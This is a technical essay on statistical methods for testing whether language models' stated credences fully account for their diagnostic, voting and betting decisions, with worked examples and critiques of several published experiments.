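Caplin and Martin's *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (2011) works out what choices should look like if people perceive the world imperfectly but act sensibly on what they perceive. The published version shows that a Bayesian who maximises expected utility is distinguished by the fact that she could not do better by replacing one action with another everywhere she chose it. Suppose, as before, that the penalty is 100 for treating a healthy patient and 1,000 for leaving an ill one untreated. The model left 540 patients untreated, of whom 120 were ill, for a total penalty of 120,000. Treating all 540 would have reduced the penalty to 42,000, for the 420 who were healthy. So no Bayesian who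 maximises expected utility with those penalties could have made these choices.

This reasoning assumes that decision-makers understand how their perceptions relate to the likely results of their actions. The conditional-independence test requires neither that assumption nor the penalties, but it does require a credence for every case. The experimenter groups the cases by credence and computes the state-dependent choice data separately for each group.

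### Diagnoses, votes, thresholds and bets

Apart from the choice to diagnose, reject or defer, the menus in the table come from the sixteen prompts that Smolin and Wilder used to infer latent beliefs. Some of those prompts concerned Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves.

| Menu | Example | What determines where the model switches |
|---|---|---|
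| Diagnose, reject or defer | Does the patient have structural heart disease? | How bad the model takes each error, and deferring, to be |
| Vote or don't | Would you vote to eliminate this player? | How bad the model takes each error to be |
| Act above a threshold | Screen for kidney disease if its probability is at least 10% | The instruction |
| Act under stated costs | Missing the disease is 9 times as costly as needless screening | The cost ratio |
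| Accept or decline a bet | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | The payoffs and the model's attitude to risk |

The last three examples should all lead to the same decision. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if he is healthy, while declining it gains and loses nothing. At a credence of p, accepting has an expected gain of

rp − (1 − p) = (r + 1)p − 1.

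This is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1).

Now suppose that missing an illness costs r times as much as screening a healthy patient, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If we set the cost of needless screening at 1, then screening has an expected cost of 1 − p and not screening has an expected cost of rp. Screening is cheaper when 1 − p < rp, which again means that p exceeds 1/(r + 1). Both problems are therefore equivalent to an instruction to act above the threshold

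t = 1/(r + 1).

Smolin and Wilder used four values of r.

| r | Bet | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gain 2 or lose 1 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | Gain 4 or lose 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 9 | Gain 9 or lose 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 19 | Gain 19 or lose 1 | 19 | 5% |

The equivalence holds for an agent that cares only about expected points or costs. An agent that minds losing a point twice as much as it enjoys gaining one would accept the bet only when rp > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/(r + 2). At r = 9, its threshold would be 18% instead of 10%. Smolin and Wilder found that models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was worded as a bet, though the difference largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined.

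A model can pass the screening-off test even if it switches actions at a credence other than the instructed threshold, so the threshold mainly helps the experimenter predict where the switch will occur.

But giving the model an explicit threshold also changes the task, because it amounts to an instruction to estimate a probability and compare it with a number. A pass may then show only that the model can follow this rule when told to. An open question about screening or diagnosis is closer to what a doctor would ask, and it better tests whether the model relies on its credence unprompted. But the experimenter doesn't know in advance at what probability the model will switch from one action to another, and the model may choose the same action for almost every patient.

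### What a finite menu can reveal

Suppose the loss is 10 for missing an illness, 5 for wrongly diagnosing one, and 2 for deferring, whether or not the patient is ill. At a credence of p that the patient is ill, rejecting the diagnosis has an expected loss of 10p and making it has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). An agent that minimises expected loss will reject when p is below 0.2, defer between 0.2 and 0.6, and diagnose above 0.6. If the loss for deferring were 4, deferring would never be the best option, and the agent would switch from rejecting to diagnosing at one third.

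With two world states, the expected utility of each action is a straight line in p, the credence in one of the states, so each action is best over one unbroken range of credences or not at all. A menu of J actions therefore divides the credences into at most J ranges, and the agent always does the same thing within each. In the game that Blanco and colleagues used, for example, a player who refuses to cooperate gets 10. If she cooperates, she gets 14 if her partner cooperates too and 7 if he doesn't. If she cares only about her expected payoff, her choice shows only whether she thinks the chance of his cooperating is above or below 3/7. Random choice blurs these boundaries, but most of the variation in an agent's choices will still occur near them.

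This limits how much residual dependence an experimenter can observe. *Conditional mutual information* (CMI) measures that dependence in bits:

I(A; θ | p) = H(A | p) − H(A | p, θ).

Here H(A | p) is the *entropy* of the action given the credence. To calculate it, we take the share s of cases that get each action at a given credence, add up −s log₂ s over the menu, and average over the credences. It is 0 if all cases with the same credence get the same action, and 1 bit if they divide evenly between two actions. H(A | p, θ) is the same quantity when the state is known as well. Entropy is never negative, so

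I(A; θ | p) ≤ H(A | p) ≤ log₂ J.

The CMI is symmetric in the action and the state, so it also cannot exceed the entropy of the state given the credence, which is at most 1 bit when there are only two states. Adding a third action raises log₂ J from 1 to about 1.58 but does not change this second limit. The third action helps by creating another boundary at which choices can vary.

The entropy of the action is often the tighter limit on the CMI. In the opening example, the model that treated more of the ill treated 460 of 1,000 patients, so the entropy was nearly 1 bit and the CMI was about 0.11 bits. If it had treated 980, the entropy would have been 0.14 bits. Even if all 20 untreated patients had been healthy, the CMI would have been only about 0.015 bits, because 41% of the treated patients would have been ill, compared with 40% of all patients. The model could have known much more about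 the patients than its choices revealed.

A longer menu can reveal differences between predictions that a yes-or-no answer would hide. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three language models predict whether other models would answer mathematics questions correctly, and stake between 1 and 100,000 fictional coins on each prediction. The predictions were right 74% of the time when the models staked 1,000 coins or fewer, and in 168 of 170 cases when they staked 40,000 or more.

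However, the stakes also depended on things other than confidence. Each model had to divide its coins among 150 predictions per round, and its balance grew from 1 million to an average of 6.7 million over four rounds. Accuracy rose too, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. If the models staked more as their balances grew, stakes and accuracy would have risen together even if the stakes had no link to confidence in particular predictions. For a screening-off test, it would be better to give the model a fresh conversation and the same budget for every case.

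### Putting thresholds where the credences are

Suppose a model states three different credences, each for 1,000 patients. Within each 1,000, it can distinguish two equal-sized groups, whose true risks are 4 percentage points above and below the stated credence, and it bases its decisions on these finer estimates. Its stated credences therefore leave out information it acts on. To show which menus would reveal this, the table gives the illness rates among patients the model screens and those it doesn't, under each of the four instructed thresholds.

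| Stated credence | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Screens all | 14% v. 6% | Screens none | Screens none |
| 20% | Screens all | Screens all | 24% v. 16% | Screens none |
| 33% | Screens all | Screens all | Screens all | 37% v. 29% |

The 5% threshold doesn't reveal the omission at any credence. Each of the others reveals it at one credence and misses it at the other two, where the model treats everyone alike. An experimenter who used only the 50% threshold would conclude that the model had passed perfectly. Using all of the last three thresholds reveals the omission at every credence.

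The number of cases near each threshold also matters. With 1,000 patients at a credence of 10% and a threshold of 10%, 70 of the 500 screened patients would be ill, compared with 30 of the 500 unscreened, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce. With 100 patients, the numbers would be 7 and 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Testing whether choices shift as the credence changes requires a wide range of credences, but the screening-off test can use only cases at credences where the model's choices vary. If 200 cases are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the model's choices vary only between 5% and 15%, only about 20 cases can contribute to the screening-off test. Using several menus with different thresholds lets an experimenter keep the wide range and still have a threshold near most of the cases.

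Smolin and Wilder used the same four thresholds for every task. These thresholds suit kidney disease, which about 18% of the test patients had, better than Werewolf, where the player in question was a werewolf in about 48% of the test cases. A model whose credences stay close to 48% would vote to eliminate nearly everyone at all four thresholds. Smolin and Wilder had to leave 15 of 351 combinations of model, task and decision prompt out of their check for residual dependence because, in each, the model chose one of the two actions in fewer than six cases.

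### Faults in the design

A model may have seen a task's outcomes during training. If it recognises a published experiment and remembers the result, it has information about the world state that isn't in the evidence. It might also remember the result in one conversation but not the other, and fail the test for that reason alone. Smolin and Wilder included a task on forecasting social science experiments and told the models to use only the materials provided, but an instruction cannot remove what a model has already learned. Todasco generated new questions with random numbers to make it unlikely that the models had seen them. The coarse descriptions in the heart disease task also protect against memorisation, because each one fits at least 100 patients and so doesn't identify any of them.

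Some menus leave more room than others for preferences that vary with the evidence. The points in a bet are worth the same for every patient, but the benefits of screening may vary between patients. In the Werewolf prompts, Smolin and Wilder told the model to imagine that this was the last vote of the game, which removes most tactical reasons for sparing a suspect, such as waiting to see how he votes next. Yamin and colleagues accept that some such preferences will remain. If a preference is correlated with the world state through the evidence, they count it as part of the model's belief, because they cannot separate the two with their data.

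The world state may also leave out something the decision should depend on. One forecasting prompt concerned which of two experimental conditions researchers should test again to find the largest positive effect. The recorded state was only whether condition A had a higher average outcome than condition B. A model could sensibly choose A while thinking B was probably better, if A would be far better in the cases where it won. Its choice would then depend on the size of the effect, which a credence about the direction does not capture.

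Deferral is hard to interpret. Yamin and colleagues asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient and, on the next line, what it would decide if it had to. They recorded a deferral whenever the first answer was "No". A model may answer "No" because the evidence is evenly balanced, because it thinks a doctor should decide, or because its developers trained it to be cautious about medical questions. The prompt also stated no downside to deferring. An experimenter could describe deferral as ordering a further test at a stated price, so that the model can weigh it against the other actions.

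Recording every deferral as the same action discards the answer the model gives when forced to choose. Suppose a model defers on 600 patients at a credence of 0.4, and 240 of them are ill. When forced, it answers "Yes" for 300 patients, of whom 160 (53%) are ill, and "No" for the other 300, of whom 80 (27%) are ill. A menu of three actions loses this difference because all 600 patients are recorded as deferrals. Splitting deferrals by forced answer, which makes a menu of four, would preserve it.

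Some replies cannot be read as a choice. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if all sixteen of a model's replies about it were readable. This rule kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases and 80% of the forecasting cases for Llama 3.1 70B. In Todasco's experiment, one model never completed the betting task, so he replaced it with another.

Dropping unreadable replies is harmless if they are unrelated to the action and the world state, but otherwise it can change the result. The model from the opening example treats half of the ill and half of the healthy at a credence of 0.4, and so passes. Suppose it sometimes writes a long warning instead of a clear "don't treat", which makes its reply unreadable for half of the untreated ill patients and a quarter of the untreated healthy ones. Dropping those replies leaves 100 ill and 225 healthy untreated patients, so 31%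 of them are ill, compared with 40% of the treated, and the model appears to fail. If the experimenter instead counts an unreadable reply as a separate action, they will see that 57% of the patients with unreadable replies were ill, and that the apparent failure came from the warnings.

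## Statistical tests of conditional independence

The experiment produces a list of cases, each with a credence p, an action A and a true state θ. Even if the credence screens off the action from the state, the treated and untreated patients at a given credence will rarely be ill at exactly the same rate. A statistical test measures the remaining dependence between A and θ and compares it with what chance would produce.

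*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) sorts the common tests into six families, based on partial correlations, contingency tables, regression, nearest neighbours, kernels and machine learning. These tests lose power as the number of conditioning variables grows, which matters less here because there is only one. However, the credence is continuous while the action and the state are categorical, which makes testing harder. The paper lists two open problems that apply here: testing such mixtures without binning the continuous variable, and controlling errors in small samples.

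### Comparing cases within strata

The simplest method has three steps.

1. Group the cases into strata with equal or similar credences.
2. In each stratum, count the ill patients the model treated, and subtract the number expected if treatment and illness were unrelated.
3. Add up these differences and divide by the standard deviation that the sum would have by chance.

In the opening example, the failing model had a credence of 0.4 for each of 1,000 patients, 40% of whom were ill, and it treated 460 of the 1,000. If treatment were independent of illness given the credence, we would expect 184 of the treated patients to be ill, but 280 were. The excess of 96 is more than twelve times the standard deviation expected by chance, which is 7.7.

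Shuffling is another way to estimate what chance would produce. The experimenter randomly reassigns the actions among the patients in each stratum, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value, which is unrelated to the credence p, is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. This test is valid at any sample size if all the patients in each stratum have exactly the same credence.

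Mixing different credences within a stratum causes the same problem as pooling, on a smaller scale. A model that satisfies conditional independence can appear to fail the test only because it treats more patients when its credence is higher.

Narrower strata reduce this error quickly. If credences are spread evenly and choices change steadily with them, halving the width of the strata cuts the spurious covariance to a quarter of its size. But narrow strata hold few patients, and a stratum in which everyone received the same action contributes nothing.

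The recalibration experiment by Yamin and colleagues probably suffered from this error. When they replaced the stated credences with recalibrated ones, their estimates of residual dependence rose in 15 of 16 comparisons, in one case from 0.075 to 0.330. They concluded that miscalibration did not explain the dependence. But they recalibrated with isotonic regression, which produces a step function and so gives many different credences the same value. Conditioning on that value is like using wide strata, so the estimates could have risen even if the model's decisions contained no information about illness beyond the stated credences.

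### Measures of residual dependence

The methods below estimate different quantities. We can calculate each one for the failing model in the opening example from the four counts.

| Measure | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information | 0.114 bits | Entropy of illness falls from 0.971 to 0.857 bits once the action is known |
| Covariance of action and illness | 0.096 | 28% are ill and treated, compared with 0.40 × 0.46 = 18.4% expected |
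| Reduction in squared error | 15.5% | Error in predicting illness falls from 0.240 to 0.203 once the action is known |

All three are zero for the model that treats half of each group.

**Nearest-neighbour CMI.** When credences are continuous, an experimenter can estimate CMI without sorting them into fixed strata. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) combines such an estimate with a form of shuffling.

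1. For each case, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two cases is the largest of their differences in credence, action and state.
2. Count the cases within that distance in credence alone (n₁), in credence and action (n₂), and in credence and state (n₃).
3. Average ψ(k) + ψ(n₁) − ψ(n₂) − ψ(n₃) over all cases. The digamma function, ψ, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.
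4. Give each case the action of one of its nearest neighbours in credence, reusing actions as little as possible, and repeat steps 1 to 3.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled estimates at least as large as the original.

To see why step 3 measures dependence, suppose 100 cases have similar credences, 46 of them share a given case's action and 40 share its state. If action and state were independent, about 18 would share both, and the expression would be close to zero. If 28 share both, the expression is roughly ln(28 × 100 / (46 × 40)), or 0.42.

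Runge recommends setting k to 10–20% of the number of cases, but shuffling among only 5 to 10 neighbours. In his simulations with 1,000 cases, shuffling among all 1,000 made the shuffled estimates too low and so produced false alarms, for the same reason that wide strata do. Shuffling among 3 or fewer left too much of the real dependence in place, so the test missed it. With suitable settings, the test controlled false alarms better than kernel-based tests in samples below 1,000. But Runge designed it for continuous variables, and it breaks ties by adding a little noise. Data on actions and disease states consist almost entirely of ties, so an experimenter should first check the method on simulated data of the same form.

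**Nested prediction.** The experimenter trains one predictor of illness on the credence alone and another on the credence and the action, then compares their errors on cases that neither has seen. In the example, the first would predict 40% for everyone. The second would predict 61% for treated patients and 22% for untreated ones, which reduces the squared error by 15.5%. If the error is measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual outcome, the average reduction for ideal predictors equals the conditional mutual information (CMI).

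Yamin and colleagues instead predicted the action, first from the credence alone and then from the credence and the state. CMI is symmetric in the action and the state, so the ideal reduction in log loss is the same number of bits as when predicting the state. In the example, it would be 11.5% of the log loss, which is a useful reference point for the percentages they report.

An irrelevant extra variable usually makes predictions on new cases slightly worse, so this method tends to miss dependence rather than report it falsely. But it can report dependence that doesn't exist if the first predictor is too crude. Suppose illness becomes much more common above a credence of 0.5, the model treats everyone above 0.5, and the predictor can only fit a straight line. Adding the action will improve the prediction because it shows which side of 0.5 the credence is on.

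**The generalised covariance measure.** *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes a test that requires only two ordinary regressions.

1. Estimate the share of patients treated and the share ill, each as a function of the credence.
2. For each patient, multiply the two residuals: Rᵢ = (Aᵢ − estimated share treated)(θᵢ − estimated share ill), where Aᵢ is 1 if the model treated the patient and 0 if not.
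3. Compute T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R).

If the credence screens off the state and the regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In the example, an ill patient who was treated contributes (1 − 0.46)(1 − 0.40) = 0.324. The average over all patients is 0.096, and T is 13.3.

The regressions need not be very accurate, because only the product of their errors matters. If both regressions are off by 3 percentage points, the spurious covariance is at most 0.0009, far below the standard error of about 0.008 for 1,000 cases. If both are off by 10 points, it could reach 0.01 and cause a false positive. With three actions, the experimenter computes T for each one and takes the largest absolute value. Shah and Peters show how to simulate the right threshold for this maximum.

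The measure averages covariances over all credences, so positive and negative covariances can cancel. If a model favours sicker patients at a credence of 0.2 and healthier ones at 0.6, the average can still be zero.

**The averaged absolute covariance.** Smolin and Wilder avoid such cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging:

E|Cov(θ, A | z)| = E[π(1 − π) · |μ₁ − μ₀|].

Here π is the share of cases with latent belief z in which the model acts, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the shares with θ = 1 among cases where it acts and where it doesn't. Smolin and Wilder estimate all three as smooth functions of z. The result is half the average amount by which learning the action changes the probability of illness. In the example, that probability rises by 21 points for treated patients and falls by 18 for untreated ones. The average change is 19.2 points, and half of that is 9.6 points, or 0.096.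 They then divide by the overall share of cases with θ = 1, which would give 24% here.

Taking absolute values biases the estimate upwards, because chance produces small positive covariances at some beliefs and small negative ones at others, and these no longer cancel. A low value is therefore better evidence of a pass than a high value is of a failure.

Their application has a further difficulty because they computed each latent belief from all sixteen of the model's answers, including the decision they were testing. If two cases have the same latent belief but the model acted in only one, its other answers must have pointed further towards acting in the case where it didn't act. Comparing such cases could hide a real dependence or create a false one.

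### Why no test works for every distribution

Suppose a test of conditional independence gives false alarms at most 5% of the time, whatever the data are like. Shah and Peters proved that if the conditioning variable is continuous, the test also detects any failure of conditional independence at most 5% of the time. It does no better than declaring a failure at random in one experiment out of twenty. The theorem holds for every sample size, even if the action and the state are categorical.

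The proof resembles the earlier example of a model that encoded its choices in its stated credences. Any model that fails conditional independence can be made to satisfy it by changing its credences very slightly, so that a credence of 0.4 becomes 0.4000001 for treated patients and 0.4000002 for untreated ones. The credence then determines the action, so the action is exactly independent of the state given the credence. Because the data have hardly changed, a test that passes the altered model at least 95% of the time must pass the original about as often.

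An experimenter can make the theorem inapplicable by ruling out such cases in advance, for example by allowing only finitely many credences. Shah and Peters point out that the problem then reduces to a separate test of independence at each value. A model that reports credences to two decimal places can give only 101 values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. With 200 cases, though, many of those values would occur only once or twice, and the experimenter would have to merge them.

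Each way of merging or smoothing requires an assumption. Stratification and local shuffling assume that choices or illness rates change little between neighbouring credences. The generalised covariance measure assumes sufficiently accurate regressions. Conditional independence is also testable if the experimenter already knows how one of the two variables depends on the credence.

These assumptions are easier to defend here than in many other applications. They exclude models that encode their actions in the seventh decimal place of a credence, and nobody would regard such digits as part of a belief. But if a model's choices change abruptly at some threshold, smoothing across that threshold could still cause false alarms.

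### Confidence intervals above zero

Yamin and colleagues estimated CMI with three nearest neighbours and calculated 95% confidence intervals from 500 bootstrap samples. They treated an interval entirely above zero as a violation, and all 16 intervals were above zero.

This test is unsound. CMI is never negative, so chance patterns in a finite sample tend to push estimates of it upwards. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* describes estimates of such quantities as necessarily biased.

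That 2013 paper uses bootstrap samples to estimate and correct the bias. A bootstrap interval alone does neither, because it measures how much the estimate varies, not how far it is from the truth.

Calculating conditional mutual information directly from counts can give an estimate with a large upward bias. For a stratum of n cases with J actions and two states, the bias is about (J − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. With 20 cases and three actions, that is 0.07 bits, even if the credence screens off the state perfectly.

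Bootstrapping causes a further problem for nearest-neighbour estimates, because redrawing with replacement creates exact duplicates, which the estimator counts as evidence of a very close relationship between the variables. Holmes and Nemenman (2019) examined this failure in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) repeats their experiment with 200 points from two variables whose correlation is 0.6 and whose true mutual information is 0.22 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Averaged over 20 bootstrap samples, the three-neighbour estimate was wrong by a factor of four.

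The intervals that Yamin and colleagues report are symmetric about their estimates, so they may have used the bootstrap only to measure the spread, in which case the duplicates would affect the width of each interval but not its centre. The estimates still look too high. For Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, the estimated CMI on the colic task was 0.42. The entropy of three actions is at most 1.58 bits, so a CMI of 0.42 bits would mean that knowing the state reduces the log loss in predicting the action by at least 27%. In their nested prediction test, the reduction was 0.6%, with an interval that included zero. The predictor may have missed some of the dependence, but it is unlikely to have missed nearly all of it.

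Comparing the estimate with estimates from shuffled data mostly solves this problem. The shuffled estimates come from the same number of cases and have much the same bias, so an estimate from the original data that exceeds 95% of them is evidence of dependence.

### Repeated queries and multiple comparisons

If a model answers five queries about each of 200 patients and always repeats its answer for a given patient, 800 of the 1,000 rows contain no new information. A test that treats the rows as independent will understate the standard error by a factor of √5, and its false-alarm rate will be 38% instead of 5%.

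The experimenter should therefore resample patients, not rows. A bootstrap should draw patients at random and keep all five rows for each. A shuffle should exchange true states between patients with similar credences, so that each patient's five rows still share one state. In a prediction test, each patient's rows must all go in the training data or all go in the test data, because a predictor trained on some of a patient's rows could use what it learned about that patient to predict the rest. Yamin and colleagues grouped rows by patient for their prediction tests. If they did not also do so for the CMI estimates, that might help explain why the two methods disagreed about colic.

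Running many tests also produces false alarms. Four models and four conditions require 16 tests. If conditional independence held in all 16 and the tests were independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 56%. Dividing the level by 16, to about 0.3%, brings that chance back to 5%. Smolin and Wilder had 351 combinations of model, task and decision prompt, and about 18 would fail by chance at the 5% level even if conditional independence held in all of them. They averaged over the prompts instead of testing each one. Each of their 2,000 bootstrap samples used the same cases for every prompt, because a model's decisions about the same patient are related across prompts.

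Trying several stratum widths and reporting the clearest result is also a form of multiple testing, so the experimenter should choose the width before looking at the outcomes.

### A check that should find nothing

Experimenters can check their methods by looking for a dependence that cannot exist. Once x is fixed, a language model's action cannot depend on θ, whether the model is rational, confused or dishonest. If a predictor already has p and x, adding θ should therefore not help it predict the action. Any real improvement must have one of three causes:

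- **Estimation error.** The predictor has not fully learned how the action depends on x. Since θ is correlated with x, it supplies some of what the predictor missed.
- **Incomplete coding.** The model's prompt contained details that the experimenter left out of the predictor's version of x.
- **Leaked outcomes.** The model had information about θ from somewhere else, such as its training data.

Yamin and colleagues made this comparison in the first version of their paper, using gradient-boosted decision trees. The table shows the percentage reduction in log loss from adding θ to p and x. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval includes zero.

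| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13.05 | 3.82 | 1.02* | 2.03 |
| Colic | 4.88 | 9.25 | 2.83 | 2.66 |
| Fever | 9.45 | 2.27 | 4.75 | 15.83 |
| Diabetes | 0.00* | 0.43* | −0.26* | 0.01 |

The gains were usually smaller than when the predictor had only p, which they considered consistent with a model whose utilities depend on the context. But 12 of the 16 gains were still statistically significant, so they concluded that the context did not explain all of the inconsistency between belief and decision.

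Including x should remove the dependence whatever caused it, including information that the model used but did not report, so a smaller gain is not evidence for context-dependent utilities in particular. The remaining gains show that something went wrong with the measurement. They cannot show an inconsistency between belief and decision, because even a completely inconsistent model would produce no gain once x was fixed.

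The most likely cause is estimation error. Eight of the 12 significant gains were on the colic and fever tasks, where the cases came from an expert's probability model and the language models could not have memorised the outcomes. The predictor had to learn from only 200 patients how decisions depended on many signs, and then predict decisions about patients it had not seen.

How much this matters for the main test depends on the cause. If the cause is estimation error, the error in the main test need not be as large, because it is much easier to learn how actions vary with a single credence than with a whole description. Incomplete coding of x doesn't affect the main test, which doesn't use x. Leaked outcomes would affect the main test too.

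An experimenter who knows the true risks can separate leaks from the other two causes by drawing a new simulated outcome for each patient from the true risk given x. The model cannot have had access to these outcomes, so if they improve the prediction as much as the real ones do, leaks do not explain the improvement.

### The same idea applied to doctors

When the decision-maker is a language model that has seen only the recorded evidence, conditioning on all of that evidence is just a check on the method. A doctor can also talk to the patient, so the same comparison can reveal something about the doctor. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison to test whether experts have information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. Its null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction is independent of the outcome, given those data.

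Their procedure, ExpertTest, works as follows.

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Calculate the total error of the predictions after these swaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the error is lower than it was for the real predictions, with ties broken at random.

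If the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded data, swapping predictions between identical patients should be as likely to help as to hurt.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score based on nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Even so, the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information missing from the score's inputs about which patients needed hospital care. An expert can have extra information but use it badly, and a language model can likewise make poor decisions that contain information missing from its credence.

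The paper notes that a particular algorithm's prediction can replace the recorded data. Substituting a language model's stated credence for that prediction, and the model's action for the expert's prediction, gives the conditional-independence test. In the opening example, pairing the 1,000 patients at random would give about 118 pairs in which the model treated an ill patient and not a healthy one, and about 22 in which it did the reverse. If treatment were unrelated to illness, the two numbers would be about equal. ExpertTest detects only decisions that are better than chance, but a model that favoured healthy patients would also fail the conditional-independence test, so the experimenter should count an imbalance in either direction.

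Alur and colleagues also prove how much imperfect pairing can matter. With L pairs and K repetitions, the false-alarm rate at level α is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from an even chance of either arrangement. It is zero if the patients in every pair have the same credence. If ε is only 0.001, then with 100 pairs, 1,000 repetitions and a level of 5%, the guarantee weakens to about 15%. This is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be much lower. Adding pairs makes the test more powerful but weakens the guarantee, especially if the new pairs match less well.

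### How many cases are enough

Suppose that all the cases have a credence of 0.4, that 40% of the patients are ill, and that the model treats half of them. With n independent cases, the difference in illness rates between treated and untreated patients has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 × 4/n) = √(0.96/n).

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The table shows the smallest difference that can be detected with that probability. The lower rows apply when the model's choices vary in only some of the cases and it treats everyone or no one in the rest.

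| Share of cases in which choices vary | 200 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 points | 6 points |
| One third | 34 points | 11 points |
| One tenth | 61 points | 19 points |

About 50 cases would be enough to detect the 39-point difference in the opening example's failing model. Detecting subtler failures takes far more cases. With 200 cases spread over the whole range of credences, a model could easily pass even if the patients it treated were 20 points more likely to be ill than untreated patients with the same credence. Asking about each patient five times would help little, because the limit comes mainly from the number of different patients.

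Experimenters who know the true risks can detect much smaller differences. Among patients with the same description, which ones turn out to be ill is noise for this purpose. Replacing each patient's outcome with the true risk given x removes this noise without changing the expected covariance. Suppose the true risks of patients with a credence of 0.4 have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their outcomes have a standard deviation of 49 points, so the smallest difference that 200 cases can reliably detect falls from 19 points to 4. Yamin and colleagues had calculated the true risks for all four of their tasks and could have done this.

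## Results on diagnosis and betting tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested three language models released in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout. They ran GPT-5 at both minimal and high reasoning settings, which made four model conditions and 16 pairs of condition and task, each with 200 cases and five repetitions. The heart disease records came from Columbia University Medical Center. The diabetes cases came from a US telephone survey that asked people whether a doctor had told them they had diabetes or prediabetes.

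### Residual dependence in the diagnoses

For each pair, Yamin and colleagues estimated the CMI between action and illness given the stated credence. They also trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict illness first from the credence alone, then from the credence and the action together. (In the first version of the paper, they predicted the action instead.) Each cell of the table gives the estimated CMI, followed by the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error on patients the forest had not seen. An asterisk marks reductions whose 95% interval lies above zero.

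| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.145; 18.4%* | 0.075; 9.9%* | 0.072; 14.6%* | 0.068; 22.4%* |
| Colic | 0.223; 6.3% | 0.190; 6.9%* | 0.422; 11.1%* | 0.175; −3.5% |
| Fever | 0.145; −0.1% | 0.094; 1.9%* | 0.329; 5.0% | 0.206; 1.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.019; 0.0% | 0.046; 0.9% | 0.270; 30.1%* | 0.035; 0.0% |
| Average reduction | 6.2% | 4.9% | 15.2% | 5.1% |

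All 16 CMI intervals lie above zero, but bootstrap intervals for CMI can do so even when the credence screens off the action. The prediction results are more informative because they could have been zero or negative. Eight of the 16 clearly exceeded zero, including those for all four models on heart disease and for Llama on three of the four tasks.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated credences leave out some of the information the models have, but that the discrepancy is small for the strongest models. The averages only partly support this. DeepSeek's average reduction is 5.1%, but its heart disease reduction is the largest of any model and its reductions on the other tasks are almost zero. The heart disease reductions average 16% across the four models, slightly more than the 15.5% for the failing model in the opening example, where 61% of treated patients and 22% of untreated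 ones were ill.

Even a 5% reduction can reflect a large difference between patients. If the credence is 0.4 for every patient, 40% of patients are ill, and the model treats half of all patients, a 5% reduction means illness is about 22 percentage points more common among the treated than the untreated.

### Why the two measures disagree

The two measures' rankings of the 16 pairs are only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of about 0.28. For DeepSeek on colic, the CMI estimate is 0.17, but adding the action made the forest's predictions 3.5% worse, and the interval for the improvement is entirely below zero.

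The figure is negative because fitting one more variable to limited data adds error. It does not rule out a dependence too small or too irregular for the forest to learn. But a CMI of 0.17 would not be small, because at any single credence, the proportional reduction in an ideal predictor's squared error is at least as large as the CMI in nats. The nearest-neighbour formula gives nats, so 0.17 implies a reduction of at least 17%, or 12% if the researchers converted their figures to bits. Averaging over credences loosens this bound somewhat, because the squared error gives little weight to patients whose outcomes are nearly certain, but if the CMI were 0.17, the forest would still have missed a large dependence.

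GPT-5 with minimal reasoning shows the same conflict on fever. Its CMI estimate of 0.145 implies a reduction of at least 10%, but the forest's interval runs from −0.24% to 0.14%. The most likely explanation is that the CMI estimates are too high.

For DeepSeek on heart disease, the mismatch is in the opposite direction, with an estimated CMI lower than expected from the 22.4% reduction in mean squared error. The cases covered the range of true risks evenly, so even someone who knew every patient's exact risk would have had a mean squared error of about 1/6. If the predictor's error was still at least this high after the reduction, it must have started at 0.215 or more and fallen by at least 0.048. For ideal predictors, the CMI in nats is at least twice the fall in squared error, so it should be at least 0.096, but the estimate was 0.068.

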